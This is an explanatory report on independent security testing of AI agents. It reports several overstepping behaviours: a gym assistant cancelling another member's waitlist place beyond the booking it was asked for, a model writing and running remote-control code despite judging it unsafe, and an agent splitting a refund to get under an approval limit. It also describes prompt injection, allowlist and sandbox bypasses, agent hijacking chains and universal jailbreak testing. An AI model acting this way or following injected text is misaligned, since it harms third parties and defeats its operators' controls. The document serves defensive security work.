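# Independent security assessment of AI agent infrastructure

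## What an AI agent runs on, and the ways of testing it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or acting on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it can send an email, change a database record or pay out money. To do this, it needs servers to run on, programs to call, passwords and keys, a store of past conversations, a network connection and logs. These ordinary computing components make up the agent's infrastructure, and an attacker can start from any of them.

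An independent security assessment of agent infrastructure is testing and review of these parts by people with no stake in the system's development, operation or approval. The practice comes from conventional computer security, where organisations have long paid outsiders to try to break in and report how they did it. Much of it carries over unchanged, but the language model at the centre of an agent is harder to assess, because it has no fixed list of things it will do and anyone who can give it text can influence what it does next.

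### One refund, part by part

Imagine an online shop that runs an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, attaches the receipt and asks for her £80 back. Shop policy lets the agent refund up to £50 on its own, but larger refunds need a member of staff.

Her message goes first to the orchestration code, ordinary software that the shop's developers wrote. This code combines the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and any relevant history into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to call a tool, the code makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. A mistake here can be as simple as carrying out every tool request without checking whose order it concerns.

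The model may run on the shop's own servers or on a supplier's. It can misread the policy, make up an order number or act on instructions from the wrong person. Its behaviour can also change when the supplier replaces one version with another.

The agent uses one tool to look up orders, another to issue refunds and a third to send email. Each sits on a tool server, a program that takes the agent's requests and passes them to the shop's systems. Tools often do more than the job needs. For example, the refund tool might accept any order number and any amount, although its developers only had the current customer in mind. In *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, lists tools that do too much among the faults it keeps finding, and adds that functions that look safe alone can become unsafe in combination. The firm draws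 on its own work and gives no counts, so it is unclear how often these faults occur. Even a tool with tight limits can allow too much. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ran only commands from an approved list. The testers still ran their own code through it, because some approved commands can start others.

The agent needs credentials to use its tools, such as a key for the payment service and a password for the order database. One key may allow both looking up orders and paying out money, or it may be stored where every program on the server can read it. The attacks in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) include collecting secrets from the places where agents commonly store them and changing the agent's own configuration.

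The agent also has a memory, where it keeps notes from one conversation to use in another. If someone plants a false note there, it can influence a later decision, such as whether to issue a refund. If the memory doesn't keep customers' data separate, the agent can give one customer's address to another. In one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, files remained after the session that created them had ended, which made it possible for one user to see another's files.

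To read the receipt, the agent runs a short script. The script should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. That isolation fails when the sandbox has an open connection to the internet or to internal storage. Eykholt and colleagues found open internet connections in both products' sandboxes, and in one product they could also reach stored copies of other subscribers' code.

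Since £80 is over the limit, the request now goes to the approval step, where a member of staff sees a short description and a button. Approval can fail if the screen shows less than the agent read. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in formatting that the human reviewer's view does not display. Approval also fails if no request reaches it. ZwillGen warns that an agent may break a consequential action into ordinary-looking steps, and here two payments of £40 would each fall under the limit.

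Logs record the prompts, tool calls and approvals. They are of little use if they omit payment amounts or if the agent's own account can edit them. The stop switch ends running sessions and withdraws the agent's credentials. It is inadequate if it closes the chat window but leaves queued payments running, or if it relies on the model to obey an instruction to halt.

The control system consists of the parts that limit and record what the agent does: the permissions on its tools and credentials, the sandbox, the approval step, the monitoring and logs, and the stop switch. A check inside the payment service that blocks refunds over £50 is part of the control system, but a line in the prompt forbidding them is not, because nothing outside the model enforces it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which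 determines what data an actor may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of acting, what it may infer, which tools it may call and what it may do. For example, a shop can correctly control whether the agent may read the kettle order (access) but forget to control whether it may send £80 (action).

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For the refund agent, the material could be the customer's message, her receipt or a product review that the agent looks up. The receipt could contain a line in white type on a white background telling the agent that a manager has approved a larger sum. A person who opened the receipt wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of its input.

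Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison misleads people. A database keeps instructions and data apart, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single stream of text containing both, so there is no boundary to repair.

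Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training a model to favour their instructions, marking off outside material or screening for suspicious wording. Screening for known phrases is unreliable, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C, writing about current models, concludes that nobody may ever fix the flaw as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Even that tentative conclusion is reason enough to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection outright.

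In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with many privileges that someone with few privileges tricks into acting for them. The refund agent could become one, since it can issue payments and the customer can't. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. The shop should ask what a dishonest customer could do if she controlled the refund tool herself. If the tool takes any order number, she could empty the shop's account. If the payment service itself checks that the order is hers, that she hasn't already had a refund and that the sum is no more than she paid, she could still get a refund she doesn't deserve, but only on her own kettle.

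Agents also differ from web applications in what they can do once an attacker controls them. A web application offers functions that its developers chose beforehand, while many agents write and run new code in response to outside input. Eykholt and colleagues describe the result as a "controllable insider threat". One team they reviewed had trusted its cloud hosting because earlier applications had run there safely, but that was little evidence that it could safely host a program that an outsider could direct.

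Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary web flaw, but a prompt injection attempt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, or work after a small change of wording. Testers therefore make many attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Judging how much a low rate proves requires statistical analysis.

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. ZwillGen retells a news story from Australia in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted window, then tried a cancellation function on another member's waitlist place and so moved its own user up by one, though the user had asked only for a booking. In some of ZwillGen's tests, the testers check for this behaviour by setting an objective, blocking the expected route and watching whether the agent asks for guidance, stops or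 looks for a way round.

### What each kind of test produces

People use the names of security tests loosely, so it helps buyers to ask what each test delivers. The standard vocabulary predates AI agents, and much of it appears in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

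A vulnerability scan is the cheapest test. A software tool probes the system and compares the responses with the signatures of known weaknesses. The client gets a list of machines and their suspected flaws, often with advice on repairs. Scanners raise many false alarms, and they cannot detect when several minor flaws add up to a serious one. On the refund agent, a scan would probably find outdated software on a tool server. It would miss that the refund tool accepts any order number, because catalogues of known flaws do not cover the shop's own code.

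A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope and time, to break into a system and show what an attacker could do. The testers gather information and attack, then gather more whenever an attack opens a new part of the system. They mostly look for chains, in which each step makes the next one possible. In the shop, an attacker might use a doctored receipt to take control of the script that reads it, then use a payment key within the script's reach to issue a refund that nobody approved. The client gets a report of the weaknesses the testers exploited, how far each one led and how to fix it. The work takes skill and can take down a live system. Scarfone and colleagues thought once a year might suffice, with cheaper scans in between.

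In a red-team exercise, the testers play a particular adversary with a particular goal, usually without warning the staff who defend the system. The closest equivalent in the 2008 guide is "covert testing", which measures the damage an intruder could do and how staff respond. The testers don't try to find every flaw, and they normally take the easiest way in. The client gets an account of what the team achieved and whether, and when, anyone noticed. Among AI developers, "red-teaming" now often means trying hostile prompts on a model in a chat window, which ZwillGen considers useful but insufficient for agents. Internal red-teaming is adversarial testing, in either sense, by people who work for the organisation that builds or runs the system.

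An audit compares the organisation with written requirements. Auditors read policies, configurations and logs, interview staff, and report the evidence that the organisation meets or misses each requirement. Scarfone and colleagues note that such examination is more likely than hands-on testing to catch weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, an auditor would ask who at the shop may press the stop switch on a Sunday, which a penetration tester might never find out.

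Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body, normally after an audit, that an organisation, product or person meets a named standard. Most readers of the certificate are customers who will never see the report behind it. Testers can hold certificates as well. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme that sets standards for tests of government departments, public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

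### The terms of a test

Before testing begins, the parties write down the scope: the systems, attackers, methods and dates that the assessment covers. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend listing the systems that testers must leave alone. The shop's model may run with one supplier and its payments with another, and in *Vulnerability and penetration testing* the UK government tells its own teams to get a supplier's explicit consent before testing its software. If the payment company refuses, the payment connection drops out of scope, and the final report has no evidence about whether it is secure. ZwillGen argues that an agent's scope has to cover the whole design, including orchestration, tools, permissions, accumulated context and environment.

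The rules of engagement, signed by both sides, authorise the testers to do things the organisation normally forbids. They also specify the hours, permitted tools, handling of data, whom to call and when to halt. When the system under test is an agent, these limits must apply to it as well as to the testers, since it may go beyond the task they set. ZwillGen fixes test accounts, prohibited actions and stop conditions before testing starts. Testers often work on a copy of the system for safety, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the live version in some way, and that the difference can hide a weakness.

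Black-box testers have only an outsider's view, while white-box testers have access to code, configuration and staff. *Penetration testing*, advice from Jisc, the UK's digital body for universities and colleges, describes a team that receives network diagrams and system details beforehand. Many assessments mix the two approaches. White-box access partly makes up for the testers' limited time. Black-box testing resembles a real attack in that the testers get no diagrams, but attackers can take as long as they like and testers have to keep to the dates in the contract. Eykholt and colleagues had the application code for one of their tests and judged that they could have managed without it, only more slowly, because a determined attacker could work out much the same information from outside.

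Findings come with severity ratings, often from low to critical, though there is no single scale. The UK government guidance calls for reports to explain how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Scarfone and colleagues advise assessors to judge each flaw in its setting instead of accepting a scanner's label. For example, a sandbox's open internet connection and a readable payment key might each rate as moderate alone, but should rate higher when both are on the same machine. ZwillGen also sorts findings by kind, because a vulnerable server needs a repair, while a model that never stops trying may need further training and a confusing approval screen needs a new design.

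Scarfone and colleagues hold that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. They consider a signed statement from staff that they made the change cheaper but less reliable. For prompt injection, even an exact repeat is weak evidence, because the developers may have blocked one wording while others still work. A sound retest would also try new wordings, and a new model or tool would justify another retest.

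### Where the tester stands

A tester can work in the development team, elsewhere in the same company, or outside it. Developers know their own agent best because they have the code and remember which parts they rushed, and they can test it every day. But they also want the product to ship, and they share the assumptions that went into it. Asked about its safeguards, one team told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged an item for the agent had consented to anything the agent did. A team that believes this has little reason to test the approval step.

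A security group elsewhere in the company has most of the development team's access but is less attached to the product. It can read the code and question the developers, and it knows how the company's other systems work. Its members aren't responsible for meeting the launch date, though they usually report, directly or indirectly, to an executive who is. The UK's housing ministry (MHCLG) allows internal testers for some tests. Under its guidance, *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, services use an approved outside firm or, by agreement, a member of the ministry's own cyber security team.

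Outside assessors start with the least knowledge of the system and see what the client shows them. They bring experience of other systems, and may bring a view that the company's own people lack. They have an interest in their fee, the next contract and their reputation, and these interests can conflict. An outside firm that helped to build the agent, or whose payment depends on a good result, has a stake in the outcome and so is not fully independent, though laws that require independence define it in their own terms. Some outsiders do what is called embedded assessment, working inside the developer with access like an employee's, which partly closes the gap in knowledge. The UK government guidance recommends bringing in a third party before a service handles real user data, partly to check that internal testing is good enough. It also advises against relying on third parties alone, since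 a team can test more cheaply and more often itself.

A pilot is a limited rollout to real users, such as letting the refund agent serve a small share of the shop's customers for a few weeks. A readiness pass is the decision that the system has passed checks chosen in advance and that the pilot may begin.

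## IBM Research's penetration tests of two agent products

Most public research on the security of AI agents concerns open-source projects. Companies rarely let outsiders examine the agents they sell, so it is hard to tell whether those are safer. Eykholt and five colleagues at IBM Research tested two such products in 2025 and published their findings in May 2026. They thought it plausible that proprietary agents would have fewer or more obscure flaws, because companies usually apply stricter coding standards and formal reviews.

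IBM Research tested an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs and a platform on which customers build their own agents. On both, the testers ran their own commands on the provider's systems. Most of the faults that let them do so were of kinds already known from older software.

### The GitHub assistant

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories and report faults in threads called issues. Installing the assistant gives it access to repositories the owner chooses and adds a set of tags. When a developer puts one of these tags on an issue, the assistant receives the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the repository. One or more agents look for the faulty lines and describe a fix. A judging step then picks one answer, by majority vote or with a language model, and the assistant posts it as a comment. If the owner has switched on editing, a second tag sets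 further agents to edit the code. Their result appears as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject.

The testers considered two kinds of attacker, contributors and owners. A contributor can read the code and open issues but cannot change the code, so this attacker has to plant instructions in an issue and wait for somebody with more authority to tag it. An owner has write access to a repository registered with the assistant, and so can also put hostile material in the code. Since the assistant was open to the public, an attacker could become an owner by registering a personal repository. This access was useful to an attacker because the assistant's servers also handled everyone else's repositories.

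Each attacker could target the hosting platform or any repository they could not write to. In a repository, they aimed to get a harmful fix accepted, plant a weakness that would surface only in other software using the code, or extract private material. On the platform, they aimed to run arbitrary code and steal keys, credentials or the provider's own code.

The testers received the application code and a diagram of the infrastructure. They tested a separate copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the live service. For the prompt injection attacks, however, they assumed an outside attacker who could see only comments, pull requests and other visible effects. They list no exclusions for this test. The language models ran on separate, isolated machines, and the testers report no findings about those.

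IBM's researchers first found that a contributor could corrupt the assistant's advice. The assistant checked a reported bug by comparing the error messages in the issue with the code, without trying to reproduce the bug. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. A contributor could therefore invent an error and instruct the assistant to alter its working copy of the code to match. The original repository did not change, but the assistant based its recommendation on the altered copy, so a developer could receive a plausible fix for a bug that did not exist.

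The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could rehearse in a private GitHub repository, adjust the wording after each failure and target a valuable repository only once the attack worked. A low attack success rate is therefore much less reassuring, because failed attempts take the attacker almost no effort and the eventual victim never sees them.

The more serious finding concerned the terminal tool, which the assistant used to run commands on its server. The developers had taken the commands that the agent used most in benchmark runs, removed the ones they thought dangerous, and permitted the rest with certain options blocked. Some of the permitted commands could still start other programs, so a contributor could write an issue that made the server run any program. An owner could do this more easily by storing a script in the repository and having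 the assistant run it.

The testers used this access to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. A container is meant to isolate a program from others on the same machine, but from this one the testers could reach stored copies of subscribers' code. A malicious issue in one project could therefore expose the private code of customers unconnected to that project.

### The agent-building platform

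The second product was a feature of a larger AI service. The provider added a library of ready-made tools to the service's existing page for experimenting with chat, so users could design an agent there, try it and publish it at a randomly generated public address.

Here the testers considered one attacker, an ordinary user with legitimate access to the design page. They mention no code or diagrams for this test. They excluded users who deliberately publish malicious agents because they did not consider this a flaw in the platform. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open how well the provider would protect visitors from an agent that a customer had built to defraud people.

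Two of the tools could run any code. One was a Python interpreter that ran code written by the model. The testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, and the model wrote and ran it despite identifying it as potentially unsafe. The other was a builder for custom tools, which accepted the user's own code and had a debugging page to run it with any input. No model took part in that step, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference.

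The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the feature as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But those safeguards protect only the customer's agent, not the provider's servers, where every experiment on the platform runs.

Inside the container, the testers found an open internet connection and very little filtering of the requests that programs make to the operating system. They also found items the provider had left there, including security certificates, settings that gave the addresses of internal services, and data about internal systems. Eykholt and colleagues say an intruder could use these to go further, but they do not claim to have done so themselves.

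They also do not report reading another customer's data in the files that remained after their sessions ended. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that an attacker could completely extract other users' sessions from all four agents it tested, because none ran different users' work in separate processes.

Eykholt and colleagues promptly gave the people responsible the technical details needed to fix the faults. The researchers do not report retesting either product, so it is unknown how many of the faults remain.

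### Why the developers' safeguards failed

After the tests, the IBM team asked the developers what protections they already had in place. The GitHub assistant's team pointed first to user approval, since they considered the tag on an issue to be consent to whatever the agent did next. But that consent does not cover instructions hidden in an issue's formatting, because the user approves the formatted page while the model acts on the raw text.

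Even if nobody hid anything, the developer would still apply the tag before the agent has decided what to do, and so would approve the task but not the steps the agent takes. The developer can object again at the pull request, but it shows only the proposed code change. It would not reveal that the assistant had run a hostile command on the server an hour earlier. An approval step like the one in the online shop, where a member of staff sees the refund and its amount, gives the reviewer a specific action to judge, provided the screen shows all the details.

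The second protection was a command filter that combined an allowlist with a denylist. Eykholt and colleagues describe it in two ways that do not quite agree. In one description, commands on the allowlist are then checked for banned options. In the other, a command that matches the allowlist skips the denylist, so a forbidden command could pass if it was attached to a permitted one. In both, the filter only compared text and could not determine what a command would do when run. An agent that writes its own commands can also produce far more variations than any list can cover.

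The third failure was in the cloud hosting, where monitoring for unusual behaviour gave weight to where an action came from. It did not flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, even though an outsider was choosing them. Eykholt and colleagues give less detail on this failure than on the other two. They do not say whether the isolated copy of the GitHub assistant had the same monitoring as the live service, or how long the testers went unnoticed.

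### The four controls

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for any agent, starting with sandboxing. Developers should treat all code that an agent runs as untrusted, run it under an account with minimal rights and let it connect only to approved addresses. The address restriction would have blocked the connection to the testers' server in both tests. Developers should also remove secrets and unneeded tools from the environment before the agent starts.

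The second is fine-grained access control. Companies often assign permissions by role, so every "assistant" may read every repository it serves. The team considers this inadequate because untrusted text influences how the agent uses those permissions. It proposes deciding each request based on the user, the repository's owner, the sensitivity of the data and the current task. An agent working on one customer's issue could then not open another customer's files. The operating system should also enforce some of these limits, so they hold even after the agent has carried out a malicious instruction.

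The third control is sanitisation, or checks on the agent's inputs and outputs. These checks would search inputs for hidden instructions, require each tool request to fit a fixed format and a policy, and filter credentials out of replies. The fourth is logging and monitoring designed for agents. The agent's steps, such as its reasoning, its actions and their results, were not always logged. Conventional logs did record its interactions with the rest of the system, but developers seldom used them to stop an action in progress because they feared slowing the agent down.

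Of these controls, sandboxing and access control limit the damage when an injection succeeds. Searching for hidden instructions is meant to stop injections from succeeding, but it is no more dependable than the command filter. Checking the format of tool requests is more reliable because the permitted formats are few and known. Logging helps mostly after an attack, unless the monitor is allowed to interrupt it. All four controls are sensible responses to the findings, but the team did not apply them to either product and repeat the attacks, so the tests do not measure how much they help.

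The paper closes by arguing that most developers will get security wrong on their own. Many now leave it to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who cannot judge the risks. Eykholt and colleagues would like researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call.

### How far two tests can take us

The tests show that commercial agents can have basic faults despite whatever review they went through. Two products are too few to show how common such faults are, or that proprietary agents are generally no safer than open-source ones. The IBM team also tests products regularly and does not explain why it wrote up these two. If it chose them because they had interesting flaws, their flaws tell us little about other products.

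The team also does not report how many hours or people the work took, how many injections it tried or how many worked. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether a flaw was easy to find or took specialists a month. By contrast, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on an agent called QClaw succeeded, or 55.1 per cent. Its counts also let readers see that the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks, since all 14 reconnaissance attempts succeeded, as did 85.7 per cent of attempts to get at credentials.

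A penetration test can't show how many flaws it missed, though there are sometimes clues, such as a second team finding different flaws. Only one team did these tests. It said nothing about the separate machines that ran the GitHub assistant's models, but that isn't evidence that those machines were secure.

It is also unclear how independent the testers were. They do not name the products' owners, and they say that they test "both internal and external assets". The products may have been IBM's own, tested by a security group elsewhere in the company, or they may equally have belonged to clients or partners. The uncertainty matters less for these findings than it would for favourable ones, because a tester with a stake in a product has little reason to invent flaws in it. Such a tester has more reason to stop looking early or to leave something out.

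### OpenClaw, a few months later

To see whether agents had become safer since 2025, the IBM team reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), he said he built it in a few weeks without much testing, and it became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Eykholt and colleagues chose it partly because companies often base their own agents on popular open-source projects.

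The researchers reviewed OpenClaw's code and design as of February 2026. This was not a third penetration test, though they found a container-handling fault that could make the program unavailable. OpenClaw had more protections than either of the earlier products. It had allowlists for users, tools and plug-ins, containers for running tools, a scan of add-on "skills" for malicious code, and an automatic audit of its settings.

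The team still judged it vulnerable. Settings apply at four levels (the whole program, the agent, the session and the tool), with complicated precedence rules. Users can easily write a valid policy that differs from what they meant, and an automatic audit cannot detect that. The main session also ran outside any sandbox by default, with all of the user's rights. The agent could reach its own code and settings, so a successful injection could, in theory, be used to make it switch off its protections. The team considered this a consequence of giving an agent the power to act as its user, rather than an ordinary bug.

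The team's table of defences lists formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, for six components. For one of these, authorisation, it is the only defence listed. The verification could not be checked because, according to a note, the repository with the proofs had been removed or retracted and the details were unknown.

Later work found faults in the sandbox and the allowlist themselves. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes how OpenClaw passed sandbox settings to Docker, the container software, without checking them, so anybody who could change those settings could open a route from the container to the host machine. OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults for isolation, and the fix required a new 208-line module to check the settings. In May, The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation,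 and Persistence* (2026) described four more flaws, which the security company Cyera had reported and OpenClaw had fixed. One let unapproved commands through the allowlist, much like the flaw in the GitHub assistant. Two let an attacker read or write files outside the sandbox by exploiting the time between a check and the action it was meant to control. The last arose because OpenClaw accepted a caller's own claim to be the owner.

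In September 2026 the project announced the results of an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a digest of that announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and states that the project had fixed everything that needed action. Recurring problems included permissions that did not carry over properly between steps of a request, and checks that examined one thing while the program acted on another.

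Trail of Bits did the work under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws. According to Xakep, Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, and OpenClaw was to move to a separate foundation. The programme behind the audit therefore belongs to his employer. Under a strict definition, this connection could count against the audit's independence, though it does not make the results wrong.

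Severity ratings also depend on what a project regards as a flaw. In a post on its security reports, OpenClaw says that 109 arrived marked critical, of which the maintainers published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. By their account, many of the rejected reports objected only that the agent could run commands, which it is meant to do. The maintainers want evidence that somebody crossed a boundary the project had promised to defend, and they probably could not manage the volume of reports otherwise. But the IBM team's chief worry was that the agent acts with all of its user's power, which OpenClaw intends. An audit based on the project's own list of boundaries could therefore find no critical flaws without addressing that worry.

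### An uninvited test at McKinsey

Old kinds of flaw also let an outsider into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (March 2026) that its AI agent gained full read and write access to Lilli's live database within two hours, without a password. By its account, 22 of more than 200 documented entry points required no login, and one of those was open to SQL injection. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and the instructions that govern Lilli's answers, which an intruder could have rewritten. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and said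 it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files whose names CodeWall listed were stored separately and "never at risk". The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall published no proof of its figures and did not clearly distinguish what its agent could have reached from what it read. He also doubts whether McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws, which Price treats as permission, covered Lilli's live systems.

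## ChatGPT agent and the government testers

Unlike CodeWall, which tested McKinsey's platform uninvited, the government researchers who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 had OpenAI's consent, early access and regular contact with its engineers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The accompanying *ChatGPT agent system card* lists a browser that runs on a remote machine, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. A user can log in to a website through the remote browser and leave the agent to finish a job there, so anyone who takes control of that session can act as the user.

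Two public bodies tested ChatGPT agent under voluntary agreements. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has since changed its name, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The other was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

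### Two flaws and a hijacked agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) gives the fullest public account of this testing. CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI extended this work to product security. CAISI's team used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how its parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version.

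The team found two new flaws. OpenAI has not published their technical details, but says that under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where she had logged in.

CAISI at first thought that both flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's built-in security measures would block their use. After further analysis, the team bypassed those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection. The combined attack also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

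OpenAI does not say how many attempts the figure of about 50 per cent is based on. If CAISI made only ten attempts and five succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Even 19 per cent would be bad for users, since an attacker could plant the same material where many people's agents would read it.

OpenAI probably fixed the two software flaws, since nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. If so, the fix broke this attack chain, but an attacker who found another flaw could still combine it with hijacking. The post does not cover whether CAISI repeated its attack after the fix, or whether anyone else had exploited the flaws before.

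The flaws were in a released product, so testing before launch, which included outsiders, had evidently not eliminated them. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. CAISI's attack defeated some AI-based protections, but OpenAI does not say whether these monitors were among them.

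The testers were independent of OpenAI, but almost everything the public knows about their findings comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement issued on 25 September, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the two companies' posts for details. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI left anything out, though it had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, and NIST was unlikely to recommend an account it thought wrong.

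### Why separate teams miss a chain

Suppose the online shop hires two teams to test its refund agent. One team tests the ordinary software and finds a maintenance page on the refund tool's server that requires no password. The page accepts requests only from the machine where the agent runs its scripts. Customers cannot reach that machine, so the team rates the flaw as minor.

The other team tests the model and finds that a doctored receipt sometimes makes the agent run a script the customer has written. The script runs in a sandbox with no keys or customer data, so this team also rates its finding as minor. But a dishonest customer could use the receipt to run a script that opens the maintenance page and raises the refund limit.

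Each team described its own layer correctly but wrongly counted on the other layer for protection. The software team assumed that the agent would not work for an outsider, and the model team assumed that a hostile script could do no harm in the sandbox. More hours on the same tasks would not have corrected either assumption, because each team would have had to test something outside its scope.

Severity ratings can make this worse. A manager who receives two lists of findings will usually deal with the serious ones first, and the two halves of the attack sit near the bottom of different lists. Somebody has to check whether any minor finding on either list supplies a condition that another needs. CAISI did something similar when it went back to two flaws it had written off. A team with a few days left on its contract might have reported both as low risk and moved on. OpenAI attributes the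 success partly to the mix of people at CAISI, who knew both conventional security and agent hijacking.

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for evidence on agent security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* focuses on the risks that arise when a model's output controls software, rather than the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. Separating the two is sensible for an inquiry, but dividing an assessment the same way would be risky unless someone also tested combinations, because the attack on ChatGPT agent needed both kinds of weakness.

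### The UK institute's tests of misuse

CAISI had studied how an outsider could attack the agent's user, while the UK institute studied what a malicious user could get from the agent. From May 2025, its researchers tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT agent and the model GPT-5 for biological harm. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a system's safeguards for many different harmful requests.

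OpenAI gave the government testers far more access than an attacker would have. They received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on the company's policies. They could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models produce before classifying a conversation. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so the team could test others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

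The work continued through the release of the agent in July and of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's code, change how it enforced its policies, and further train its classifiers (programs that sort acceptable content from forbidden content).

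Testing the whole product was especially useful because it let the institute find settings that allowed harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing only the classifier would have missed them, since even a perfect classifier can't block content it never receives.

According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban anyone who tried. But bans were turned off during testing, so the exercise did not measure how quickly an attacker would be banned. OpenAI also says malicious users without the institute's access would find some of the failures much harder to discover. It concludes that ongoing collaboration yields more than a single test before release.

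### One model, old and new attacks

Many evaluations of agents use a fixed set of published attacks. This takes little effort and lets people compare models, but it leaves out what an attacker would try after those attacks failed. In January 2025 the US institute (now CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how much this omission matters.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task with a planted instruction to do something harmful, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent follows that instruction. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Developers have since replaced that model several times,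 so the study is useful today mainly for its comparison of attackers.

CAISI's staff first fixed faults in the framework and added harmful tasks it lacked. The new tasks included running a program from an untrusted source, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing a personalised fraudulent message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried out all three.

Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red-teamers had not used during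 development, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target's surroundings.

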